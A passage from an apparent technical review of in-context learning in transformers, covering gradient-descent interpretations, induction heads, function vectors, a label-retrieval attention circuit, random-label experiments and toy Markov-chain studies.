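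This dependence on the query is an important difference from fine-tuning, which produces the same weights for all queries. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the theorem to the Llama and Gemma architectures and finds that the changes do not immediately combine into one update that works for every query. Dherin and colleagues tried to approximate such an update by fitting a single matrix to as many as 100 sample queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the approximation improved as the number of samples grew, even on queries outside the sample.

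In a standard transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. The full theorem therefore adds $\delta$ to a bias, a vector of constants that the block adds to its output. Dherin and colleagues checked this version in a ten-layer transformer, where the results with the context and with the altered weights differed by only about one millionth. The theorem shows that the two calculations have the same result, but the network never computes $\Delta W$.

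### Why the gradient-descent form proves little

If the context grows by one token at a time, the theorem gives a sequence of weight matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2$ and so on. Dherin and colleagues showed that each change has the form of a gradient step, with a loss that depends on how much the new token alters the attention output. They also remark that this form follows algebraically from any additive update. For any change $G_i$ and any step size *h*,

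$$W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i) \quad\text{if}\quad L_i(W) = -\tfrac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{\top}W)$$

The trace here is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries, so $L_i$ is linear in *W* with slope $-G_i/h$. If throws of a die move a single weight *w* up by 2 and then down by 3, these moves are gradient steps of size 1 on the losses −2*w* and 3*w*, even though the die is not learning.

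The result also holds for a network with random weights and for a prompt that contains no task, so it does not by itself show learning. Learning would require the loss to measure error on the task. Dherin and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the loss sometimes does. One is that, with linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the update becomes one gradient step on the ordinary squared error, as in the worked example.

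The researchers also compared the implicit updates with actual fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the MLP matrix of a one-layer transformer, trained on linear functions of two variables, on the demonstrations one at a time with a tuned step size. As the number of demonstrations grew, test error fell similarly under both procedures, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is evidence of learning, but it comes from a tiny network trained on the same kind of task used to test it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory and tests it on a five-layer transformer, again with linear regression, and leaves models trained on language to future work.

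### Tests on pretrained language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues had already made the comparison on language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022). They showed that, without the softmax, attention to the demonstrations adds a sum of value–key products to the matrix that processes the query. Gradient descent also adds a sum of products to a matrix, but with error signals in place of the values. The algebra does not require a model's value vectors to measure errors, so the argument depends on experiments.

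The researchers gave GPT models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights up to 32 demonstrations from each of six classification tasks. They also fine-tuned the key and value matrices on the same demonstrations, in one pass and in the same order. Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86 percent in the smaller model and 89 percent in the larger. The two procedures changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, against about zero for random changes. (A cosine of 1 would mean identical directions.)

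The overlap in correct answers is less impressive than it looks, because in-context learning was far more accurate than fine-tuning. On SST2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, the smaller model scored 92.7 percent with demonstrations and 73.9 percent after fine-tuning. With demonstrations, it would have got most of the queries that fine-tuning corrected right anyway, and the overlap was 91.8 percent. On a harder version with five labels, the overlap was 66.7 percent and the accuracy 45.0 percent, so accuracy alone cannot explain the overlap there, but some queries may be easier for any method.

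*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in Dai and colleagues' similarity measure. It rescales the attention outputs before subtracting them, which can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Untrained networks, which cannot learn in context, scored about as high. A second measure, based on which tokens the attention heads attend to, scored the trained model higher on some tasks but not on others.

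Deutch and colleagues also noted that each layer in a forward pass depends only on the layers before it, while ordinary fine-tuning adjusts each layer using information from later layers as well. A version of fine-tuning that trained every layer separately resembled in-context learning more closely, but the average similarity was still only 0.17.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, ran a broader set of tests on LLaMA-7B, starting with whether the order of the demonstrations matters. Order cannot matter in gradient descent on a whole batch, because it adds up the contributions of the demonstrations. But LLaMA's output probabilities varied considerably across ten orderings of eight demonstrations from AGNews, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic.

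Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it processes one demonstration at a time. If the second demonstration in the worked example were (2, 5), *w* would end at 1.12 in one order and 1.10 in the other. Shen and colleagues tested sequential versions and found them much less sensitive to order than in-context learning. But they trained for up to 200 passes, and the sensitivity faded with training, whereas Dai and colleagues had used a single pass. The order test therefore rules out whole-batch gradient descent but is weaker evidence against the sequential kind.

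Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens. The lists from in-context learning and fine-tuning were less alike than those from two orderings of the same demonstrations, which suggests that the two procedures changed the model's output differently. The gap was about as large in smaller models. However, most pairs of models fine-tuned with different step sizes or for different lengths of time also had little overlap, so in-context learning could still match a fine-tuning run they did not try. Fine-tuning also needed more data. On AGNews, it reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and 69 percent with 512. Shen and colleagues describe the 69 percent figure as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

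Their objection that the constructed weights are too sparse is weaker. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, and LLaMA's own matrices are much less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, so a network could perform the same computation with far fewer zeros.

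### Two meanings of gradient descent

Deutch and colleagues point out that researchers use the term "gradient descent" for different things, which causes part of the disagreement. Von Oswald and colleagues mean descent on a small model that exists only in the activations, like the single weight *w* in the worked example. Dai and colleagues mean descent on the transformer's own weights.

For a small implicit model, the proofs show that suitable transformer weights exist, and in the experiments, training on regression problems finds them. Shen and colleagues stress that this does not show that pretraining on text produces such weights. More recent theory has the same limitation. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) consider prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They prove that attention can combine these as in REINFORCE,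 a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

Evidence from pretrained models is mostly against the idea that in-context learning works like an update to the transformer's own weights. No experiment has shown that a language model responds to demonstrations the same way it would after fine-tuning on them. The language model might still fit a small implicit model to the demonstrations somewhere in its layers. Shen and colleagues looked for one by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer and found a similar gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning, but they could not test every subset of the weights.

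## The attention circuits that carry out in-context learning

Bayesian inference and implicit weight updates describe what in-context learning might compute. Researchers have also looked for the parts of pretrained language models that do this computation, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from the demonstrations to the query.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After "red fox saw red", it makes "fox" more probable. Olsson and colleagues trace this behaviour to a pair of attention heads in different layers:

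1. At "fox", a head in an earlier layer copies information from the previous token. The residual stream at that position now also records that "red" came before.
2. At the second "red", the induction head's query vector matches the key of any position that "red" came before. The head therefore attends to "fox", copies it and raises its logit.

The heads must be in different layers because the induction head reads the other head's output. The mechanism does not depend on the meaning of the tokens, so it also works on nonsense. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses this to detect induction heads. It gives a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each repeated token, it measures how strongly each head attends to the token that followed that token's first occurrence.

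However, an induction head cannot translate by literal copying. In the prompt "hello → bonjour, thank you → merci, goodbye →", the last token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows came before "bonjour" and "merci". A head that matched only the arrow would make those two words more probable, but neither is a translation of "goodbye".

### Function vectors

A function vector is an internal vector that encodes the demonstrated task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method for extracting one, and Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, set it out in detail. For the task of naming a country's capital, the steps are:

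1. Run the model on many prompts such as "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Egypt →" and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompts no longer reveal the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. Repeat this for every head.
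4. Add up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, of which Davidson and colleagues used 20. The sum is the function vector.

Researchers then add the vector to the residual stream, usually about a third of the way through the layers, while the model processes a new prompt. The model may answer "Cairo" when given only "Egypt →". Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to prompts with shuffled answers, and in most of the models they tested, this recovered most of the accuracy that correct demonstrations give.

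*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* treats the vector as a reference to a function that later layers must apply to the query, because adding the vector in a late layer has almost no effect. If the vector only encoded which words to make more probable, adding it late should still work.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, traced function vectors back to single demonstrations. They extracted a vector for each demonstration by blocking attention so that the last token could read only that demonstration and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector of the whole prompt, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.925. Later demonstrations usually had more influence, but influence also depended on how clearly a demonstration showed the task. In prompts that mixed ambiguous demonstrations, such as "B → B", which fits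 both capitalising and copying, with unambiguous ones, such as "c → C", which fits only capitalising, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference was weaker when the researchers cut attention between demonstrations, so it depends partly on later demonstrations attending to earlier ones.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each model, they took the top 2 percent of heads on the random-token test for induction and the top 2 percent on the function-vector score from step 3. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. The scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction test, and induction heads ranked about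 as high on the function-vector score.

The researchers then used ablation, which means disabling a head and measuring the effect. They replaced the head's output with its average over many prompts, because setting it to zero can put the network into a state that doesn't normally occur. Ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, but the loss might have come from heads that also scored well as function-vector heads. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, and when they ablated one type of head, they left alone any that scored in the top 2 percent for the other type. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably. The two ablations had similar effects only in the smallest model.

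This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who gave induction heads the main role. Much of the disagreement comes from whether in-context learning is defined narrowly or broadly. Olsson and colleagues used a broad measure, the drop in loss over the course of a document. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million weights, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

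The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads. These heads are selected for raising the probability of right answers in few-shot prompts, which is close to what the ablations measure, while induction heads are selected for their attention pattern on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by testing accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to select heads. The result also depends on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers several times. Both kinds of model relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than an ordinary model did.

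### What a single function vector leaves out

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a function vector, which they call a task vector, works like a single demonstration distilled from the original ones. They take the vector from the residual stream at the last arrow instead of adding up the outputs of selected heads. Their argument builds on the link between linear attention and gradient descent. In that setting, a single demonstration with input *u* and output *v* gives the rank-1 matrix $W = vu^{\top}$, so the result for any query is a multiple of *v*.

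A matrix of this kind cannot perform most tasks that run in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". Let *x* and *y* be the vectors of a lower-case letter and its capital. The task requires $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both results are multiples of *v*, so $y = cx$ for some number *c*. It follows that

$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

and *c* must be 1 or −1. The matrix can therefore copy a vector or reverse its sign, but it cannot swap two unrelated vectors.

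Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The table gives the fraction of correct answers with the demonstrations in the prompt and with only the vector:

| Task | Demonstrations | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Upper to lower case | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Both directions mixed | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| French to English | 0.82 | 0.70 |
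| Both directions mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The letter task is the clearest case, because the model had perfect accuracy with the demonstrations. With the vector, it could still produce the right letter, but its choice of upper or lower case was close to chance. The translation results are harder to interpret, since mixing the directions also hurt performance when the model had the demonstrations. Copying and antonyms were exceptions, as the theory predicts if an antonym is roughly a reversal of sign. The proof covers only linear attention, so it applies to Llama only by analogy, though the prediction was correct. Inserting several vectors into a prompt with demonstrations helped a little. On two-way tasks with four demonstrations, Llama-13B scored 72.5 percent with several vectors and 70.4 percent with one.

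A function vector also depends on how the prompt presents the task. Davidson and colleagues extracted vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or demonstrations from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. But the heads that scored highest for instructions were mostly different from those that scored highest for demonstrations. The two top-20 lists shared only seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B.

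Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, which suggests that they contain different information. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain came from the larger total addition. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a common representation might exist in a form their method does not detect.

### A circuit for labelling sentences

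*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how attention heads work together on one kind of task, from the demonstrations to the answer, in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. A typical prompt contains up to twelve demonstrations such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude → bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends → foo". If the query is "I would not go back to that place →", the right answer is "bar". Nothing in pretraining links "bar" to bad meals, so the model has to get the mapping from the prompt.

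Gao and Gao measure results by the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other label's. Its unit is the nat, and a margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

Their main tool is activation patching. It starts with two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a single sentence. The researchers run the model on both, then rerun the first prompt with one activation taken from the second. If the margin moves toward that of the second prompt, the activation carries information about the detail. The share it carries is

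$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{first}}}{m_{\text{second}} - m_{\text{first}}}$$

where *m* is the margin. Some patches succeed trivially. Suppose two prompts differ only in their labels, and a researcher transfers the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer. The answer must then change to that of the second prompt, even in a network with random weights, because every other position receives exactly what it would receive there. Only patches limited to certain heads or layers, or to keys or values alone, are informative.

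Gao and Gao found several groups of heads with different jobs. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the main ones are:

| Group | Number of heads | Layers | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 16 | 1–9 | Detect that a label has occurred before |
| Writers | about 20 | 10–23 | Record each sentence's class at its label token |
| Query heads | 2 | 22–23 | Record the class of the query sentence |
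| Readers | about 90 | mostly 21–29 | Match the query's class and copy the label |
| Brakes | 24 | 22–34 | Work against the most recent label |

### Storing and retrieving the labels

When the model reaches the query, the residual stream at each label token holds the identity of the label and the class of the sentence before it, and patching separates these two pieces of information. In Qwen, swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt changed the margin by 7.18 nats, and the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86 percent of this change.

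Gao and Gao then kept the labels fixed and replaced the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence of the opposite class. The margin fell by 2.87 nats, and this time the effect came through the keys. In the eight reader heads with the sharpest attention, the change in the keys accounted for 0.55 nats of the fall, while the change in the values raised the margin by 0.10 nats. A new sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the wording hardly mattered.

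Keys determine where a head attends and values determine what it copies, so a label token works like an entry in a lookup table, indexed by the class of its sentence. The writer heads create this index by attending from the label back to the sentence. No single writer head accounts for more than 5 percent of the effect, but the top 20 together account for 64 to 92 percent.

At the query's final arrow, the two query heads supply the class to look up. Patching only their outputs produced 40 percent of the effect of replacing the query with a sentence of the opposite class. The readers then attend to the label tokens with matching keys and copy the labels. Ablating 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating 20 random heads raised it by 0.02.

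Gao and Gao measured how much of the effect passes through the readers by transferring the outputs of 20 of them from prompts in which a demonstration had the opposite class. Transferring everything that differed between the prompts changed the margin by 1.80 nats, and transferring only the readers' outputs changed it by 1.08 nats, 60 percent as much. In SmolLM3 the readers carried the whole effect, and in Llama about half. In Qwen, part of what the readers collect goes directly to the logits, and heads and MLPs in the last six layers process the rest.

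### The gate and the brakes

A softmax always distributes all of a head's attention, so a reader has to attend somewhere even when there is nothing to retrieve. The readers then attend mostly to the first position in the prompt, known as an attention sink. Suppose the prompt has *N* labels, and *n* of them match the query's class. If matching labels have score *L*, other labels have score 0 and the sink has score *S*, a reader's attention to the matching labels is

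$$\frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

where *r* covers all other tokens. With four labels, two matches, $e^L = 4$, $r = 1$ and $e^S = 29$, the reader gives the matching labels 8/40, or 20 percent, of its attention. Lowering *S* by 1.75 reduces $e^S$ to about 5, and their share rises to 50 percent.

The gate's duplicate-token heads detect when a label repeats, and heads in layers 20 to 23 combine the signals into one direction in the residual stream at the final arrow. Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts with no repeated labels. In three strong readers, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels' score. Such a gate would explain why Qwen retrieved the right label only about 20 percent of the time with one demonstration per class, but 60 to 80 percent with two.

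Gao and Gao have not fully traced the gate. Ablating the 16 duplicate-token heads removed only about half of the difference in the signal between prompts with and without repeated labels. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passed through the query vectors of the 20 readers. The gate is also weaker in Llama, which gave a label on 67 percent of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10 percent for Qwen.

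The brakes lower the logit of whichever label came last. Ablating all 24 raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. The brakes are still useful because they reduce recency bias, which is one reason the order of demonstrations matters. The readers attend more to recent labels, and without the brakes the model favours the last label in the prompt. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found a similar opposition in three Pythia models, where some function-vector heads write the task's answer and others cancel it.

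### How complete the circuit is

Most steps depend on many weak heads. In Qwen, no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Strengthening a few heads did not fully make up for losing the others. Ablating 17 of 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and it was still 0.46 nats below normal after the researchers multiplied the output of the other three by four.

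Gao and Gao also tested whether the circuit works alone. At the final arrow, they kept 79 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with outputs from similar prompts. About 60 percent of the margin remained. When they kept 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads, the margin was higher than in the intact model, because many of the replaced heads normally reduce it. This test covers only retrieval, since the rest of the prompt ran normally. The result also depends on the replacement values. When these were averages from ordinary text, an earlier set of 67 heads did no better than a random set.

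Some of their predictions failed. The attention formula they fitted to prompts with 12 demonstrations overestimated the readers' attention to matching labels in prompts with 18. One reader gave 18 percent of its attention to six matching labels and 19 percent to nine, so adding demonstrations mostly spread the same amount of attention over more labels.

The account covers labelling short sentences, mainly with two classes and at most twelve demonstrations, in base models of 3 to 4 billion weights. Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a working gate in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and the circuit from the base Qwen3-4B model still worked in its instruction-tuned version. They did not study instruction following, long tasks or matching among many classes.

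Within this range, they conclude that in-context learning is retrieval, with no step that resembles gradient descent. The two accounts differ less than this suggests, because the attention head that reproduced a gradient step also worked by comparing the query with each demonstration. A more distinctive finding is that the model cannot retrieve some properties of its inputs. No number of demonstrations taught it labels that depended on a word's third letter or on rules about digits, and the network did not represent these properties in a simple form at the final arrow. In similar prompts based on word parity, writing the class into the network by hand raised accuracy from 50 to 71 percent, so the readers could use the information once it was there.

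The circuit also makes induction heads harder to distinguish from other heads. Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match the class of a sentence instead of an identical token, which the test with random tokens does not measure. How much in-context learning relies on induction therefore depends partly on how narrowly researchers define induction.

### Copying or inferring hidden structure

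The definition of induction also matters in a dispute about graphs. Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B text generated by a random walk over a 4-by-4 grid of unrelated words, so each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. After enough text, the model predicted valid neighbours, and its average activations for the 16 words formed a similar grid. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had inferred the grid.

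Critics replied that induction heads were enough to explain the model's answers. Any word that has already followed "lamp" must be a neighbour of "lamp", so copying it always gives a valid answer. The grid in the activations could be a by-product of heads that copy information from the previous token. These heads mix each word's vector with a neighbour's, and averaging over many occurrences would draw neighbours' vectors together.

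Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and inference operate together. They interleaved walks over a grid with walks over a ring made of the same 16 words. When the two were mixed equally, both shapes appeared in the activations, in directions at right angles, whereas the researchers expected copying alone to produce a single blend. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to prompts that contained only ring walks moved the output 45 percent of the way toward the grid's predictions, while adding random directions had almost no effect.

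Their other evidence is weaker. Patching the last token's residual stream in late layers transferred almost the entire preference for one graph, including links that were absent from the receiving prompt. But those links could have occurred in the prompt that supplied the activations, where induction heads could have copied them. By their measure, the activations also followed the ring less closely as the context grew (the value rose from 0.785 to 0.828, where lower means a closer match). They also did not ablate induction heads, which would test the critics' explanation more directly.

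*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) provides a better test, using a hidden grid. Each grid position produced one of four words at random, and the model received only the words. After a long walk through the grid, the model gave higher logits to words from neighbouring positions, even for transitions that had not appeared. An induction head that copies only literal successors cannot do this, but one that matches words used in similar places might, much as the readers match sentences of the same class.

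Induction heads are nevertheless essential for some structured sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated them in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, and accuracy on synthetic sequences fell to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

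## When models recognise a known task and when they learn a new one

A prompt with film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" can help a language model in two ways. The model may recognise sentiment classification, which is common in pretraining text, and answer from what it already knows. It may also work out from the pairs which reviews get which label. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task recognition and task learning. A model that only recognises the task satisfies

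$$p\big(y \mid x, (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)\big) = p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

where *x* is the query and *y* the answer. The answer depends on which inputs and which labels the prompt contains, but not on which label goes with which input. Shuffling the labels would change nothing.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had run a similar test a year earlier in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (only six for the two largest models), using 16 demonstrations per prompt. When they replaced every label in the demonstrations with one drawn at random from the possible labels, scores fell by at most about 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

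Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from another source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible labels and the format.

In another test, every label in the prompt was wrong. On a two-label task, a model that learned the demonstrated mapping would get almost everything wrong. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

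These averages hid large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that GPT-J's accuracy on a hate-speech dataset was as much as 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or roughly 15 points with half the labels wrong. The least sensitive tasks were mostly ones that the model could hardly do even with correct labels.

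Accuracy also misses changes in probability that leave the model's top answer the same, such as a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 for the right label. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured probabilities on nine tasks, with as many demonstrations as fit in the prompt. On all nine, LLaMA-2-70B gave the right answers lower probability with random labels than with correct ones. Smaller models nearly always did worse with random labels too, at least on tasks where they beat guessing when given correct ones. The drop grew with the number of demonstrations, and Min and colleagues had mostly used 16.

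These results are only weak evidence that a model can learn a new task. Pure recognition cannot explain them, because random labels would not affect it. But a model that recognises sentiment classification might also detect that the labels are unreliable and become less confident, without learning any mapping from inputs to labels.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) gave models demonstrations that contradicted their pretraining. Wei and colleagues labelled positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", but scored the answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50 percent meant that the model was following the prompt. With 16 demonstrations per class, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 percent with correct labels and 22.5 percent with flipped ones. Following the flipped labels perfectly would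 have given about 10 percent. Small models' accuracy changed little and often stayed above 50 percent. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override pretraining emerges with model size.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the original GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and its accuracy fell only to about chance. Accuracy went as low as 31 percent in Google's PaLM models, but did not fall below chance in versions fine-tuned on instructions. The same fine-tuning made PaLM better at learning the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest model. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened both learning from the prompt and reliance on what familiar labels mean.

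To separate recognising a known task from learning a new one, Pan and colleagues compared correct labels, random labels and meaningless numbers reassigned to the classes in each prompt, using 16 datasets. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights beat chance by about 10 points. Larger models and longer prompts did little better with random labels, so recognition hardly improved with scale. When the labels were numbers, small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved markedly. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with numbers as with the correct labels.

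Kossen and colleagues dispute both halves of Wei and colleagues' conclusion. In their tests, even small models shifted toward flipped labels, and large ones never became as confident with flipped labels as with normal ones. With more demonstrations, this gap in confidence levelled off instead of closing. In the latent-concept formula, a strong prior only delays the switch to the demonstrated task, so a permanent gap would count against the simplest version of that account. However, the prompt length limited how many demonstrations Kossen and colleagues could add, and a gap that was closing very slowly would look much the same. The dispute is also partly about what "override" means, because a model can give the flipped answer to most queries but with low confidence.

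Learning a meaningless label is a limited kind of learning, because the model may already know the distinction and need only a new name for it. In the circuit that Gao and Gao traced, for example, "foo" and "bar" stood for classes of sentence that the network already represented. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

A stricter test needs a mapping that no training text contains. Kossen and colleagues built such a test from private messages between two of the paper's three authors, and asked models which of the two had written each message. All the LLaMA-2 models beat chance, and larger ones did better. Pretraining could have taught them that people differ in style, but not how these two people write to each other. The models therefore learned something new from the prompt, although the kind of task was familiar.

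### Recognition heads and learning heads

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) looked for attention heads that perform each function in six models with 3 billion to 34 billion weights. A head raises a token's logit by adding a vector that points in the direction of that token's output vector. A head's recognition score was high if much of its output lay in the space spanned by the label tokens' output vectors. Its learning score was the share of the output within that space that pointed toward the right label and away from the wrong ones.

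They then ablated the top 3 percent of heads on each score. In Llama-3-8B, removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were labels, correct or not, from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. Removing the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10 percent but cut accuracy by about 30 percent. The model still answered "positive" or "negative", but chose the wrong one more often.

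Scrambling the letters of the demonstrated sentences, which left the model no readable inputs to learn from, supported this division. Ablating the learning heads then made little difference, while ablating the recognition heads was as harmful as before. Induction heads mostly belonged with the recognition heads. The top 10 percent of induction heads ranked, on average, in about the top 20 percent for recognition but only around the middle for learning.

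Yang and colleagues define recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do, as identifying the set of possible labels. A model that judges a review entirely from pretraining must still choose between "positive" and "negative", and a head that helps with this choice gets a high learning score. The experiment therefore separates finding the possible labels from choosing among them, but it does not separate what the model already knew from what it learns from the prompt. That distinction is harder to test in a language model because nobody has a full list of the tasks in its training data.

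### Training on a known number of tasks

With a toy model, researchers can choose the list of pretraining tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on noisy linear functions of eight variables, with up to 16 demonstrations per prompt. They drew each function's coefficients from a fixed list and varied the length of the list between training runs.

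With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the network behaved like a Bayesian learner that considers only those tasks. It predicted well for tasks on the list and badly for others, much as Xie and colleagues' networks, trained on five concepts, failed on new ones. With longer lists, its predictions came closer to those of ridge regression, which works for any coefficients.

When the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> (16,384 and 32,768), training on more examples of each task without adding new tasks moved the network toward relying on the list, which could make it worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, the extra examples moved it toward ridge regression, even though relying on the list would have given a lower training error.

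### Identifying a chain and counting transitions

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) explain how such a change can happen. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *K* Markov chains, which move randomly between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities, fixed before training.

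The researchers compared the network with four predictors. Two generalise by counting within the sequence. 1-Gen counts how often each state has occurred, and 2-Gen counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The other two memorise the *K* tables, identify the chain that produced the sequence and look up its transition probabilities. 1-Mem identifies the chain from how often each state occurs, and 2-Mem identifies it from the transitions between states.

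Suppose there are only three states and two equally likely known chains. One follows the cycle A → B → C → A with probability 0.8 at each step, and the other follows the reverse cycle with the same probability. All other transitions, including staying in the same state, have probability 0.1. After the sequence A B C, the first chain gives the two observed transitions a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the second gives them 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. 2-Mem therefore assigns the first chain a probability of 98.5 percent and predicts A as the most likely next state. 2-Gen has no earlier transitions from C to count, so it assigns all three states equal probability.

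Suppose the sequence comes from a new chain that tends to stay at C, and continues as A B C C C C. Both known chains give C → C a probability of 0.1, so the repeats do not help 2-Mem distinguish between them, and it still predicts A. 2-Gen counts three C → C transitions and predicts another C. In the table, the counting predictors start every count at one, so that transitions absent from the sequence still get a nonzero probability.

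| Predictor | Probability of A after A B C | Probability of C after A B C C C C |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 2-Gen | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1-Mem | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2-Mem | 0.79 | 0.10 |

Identification needs less evidence when the chain is known, but fails on a new chain that differs enough from the known ones. In the first column, 1-Mem does worse than 2-Mem because the two known chains visit every state equally often, so they cannot be distinguished by how often each state appears.

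### Why generalisation appears and then vanishes

The network's predictions match each of these predictors in different phases of training. It starts with 1-Gen for almost any *K*, and what follows depends on two thresholds:

- Below about 94 chains, the network moves to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. It never learns to handle new chains well.
- Between about 94 and about 7,000 chains, it switches abruptly to 2-Gen and can predict new chains. With enough further training, it moves to 2-Mem and loses this ability.
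- Above about 7,000 chains, it appears to stay at 2-Gen however long training lasts.

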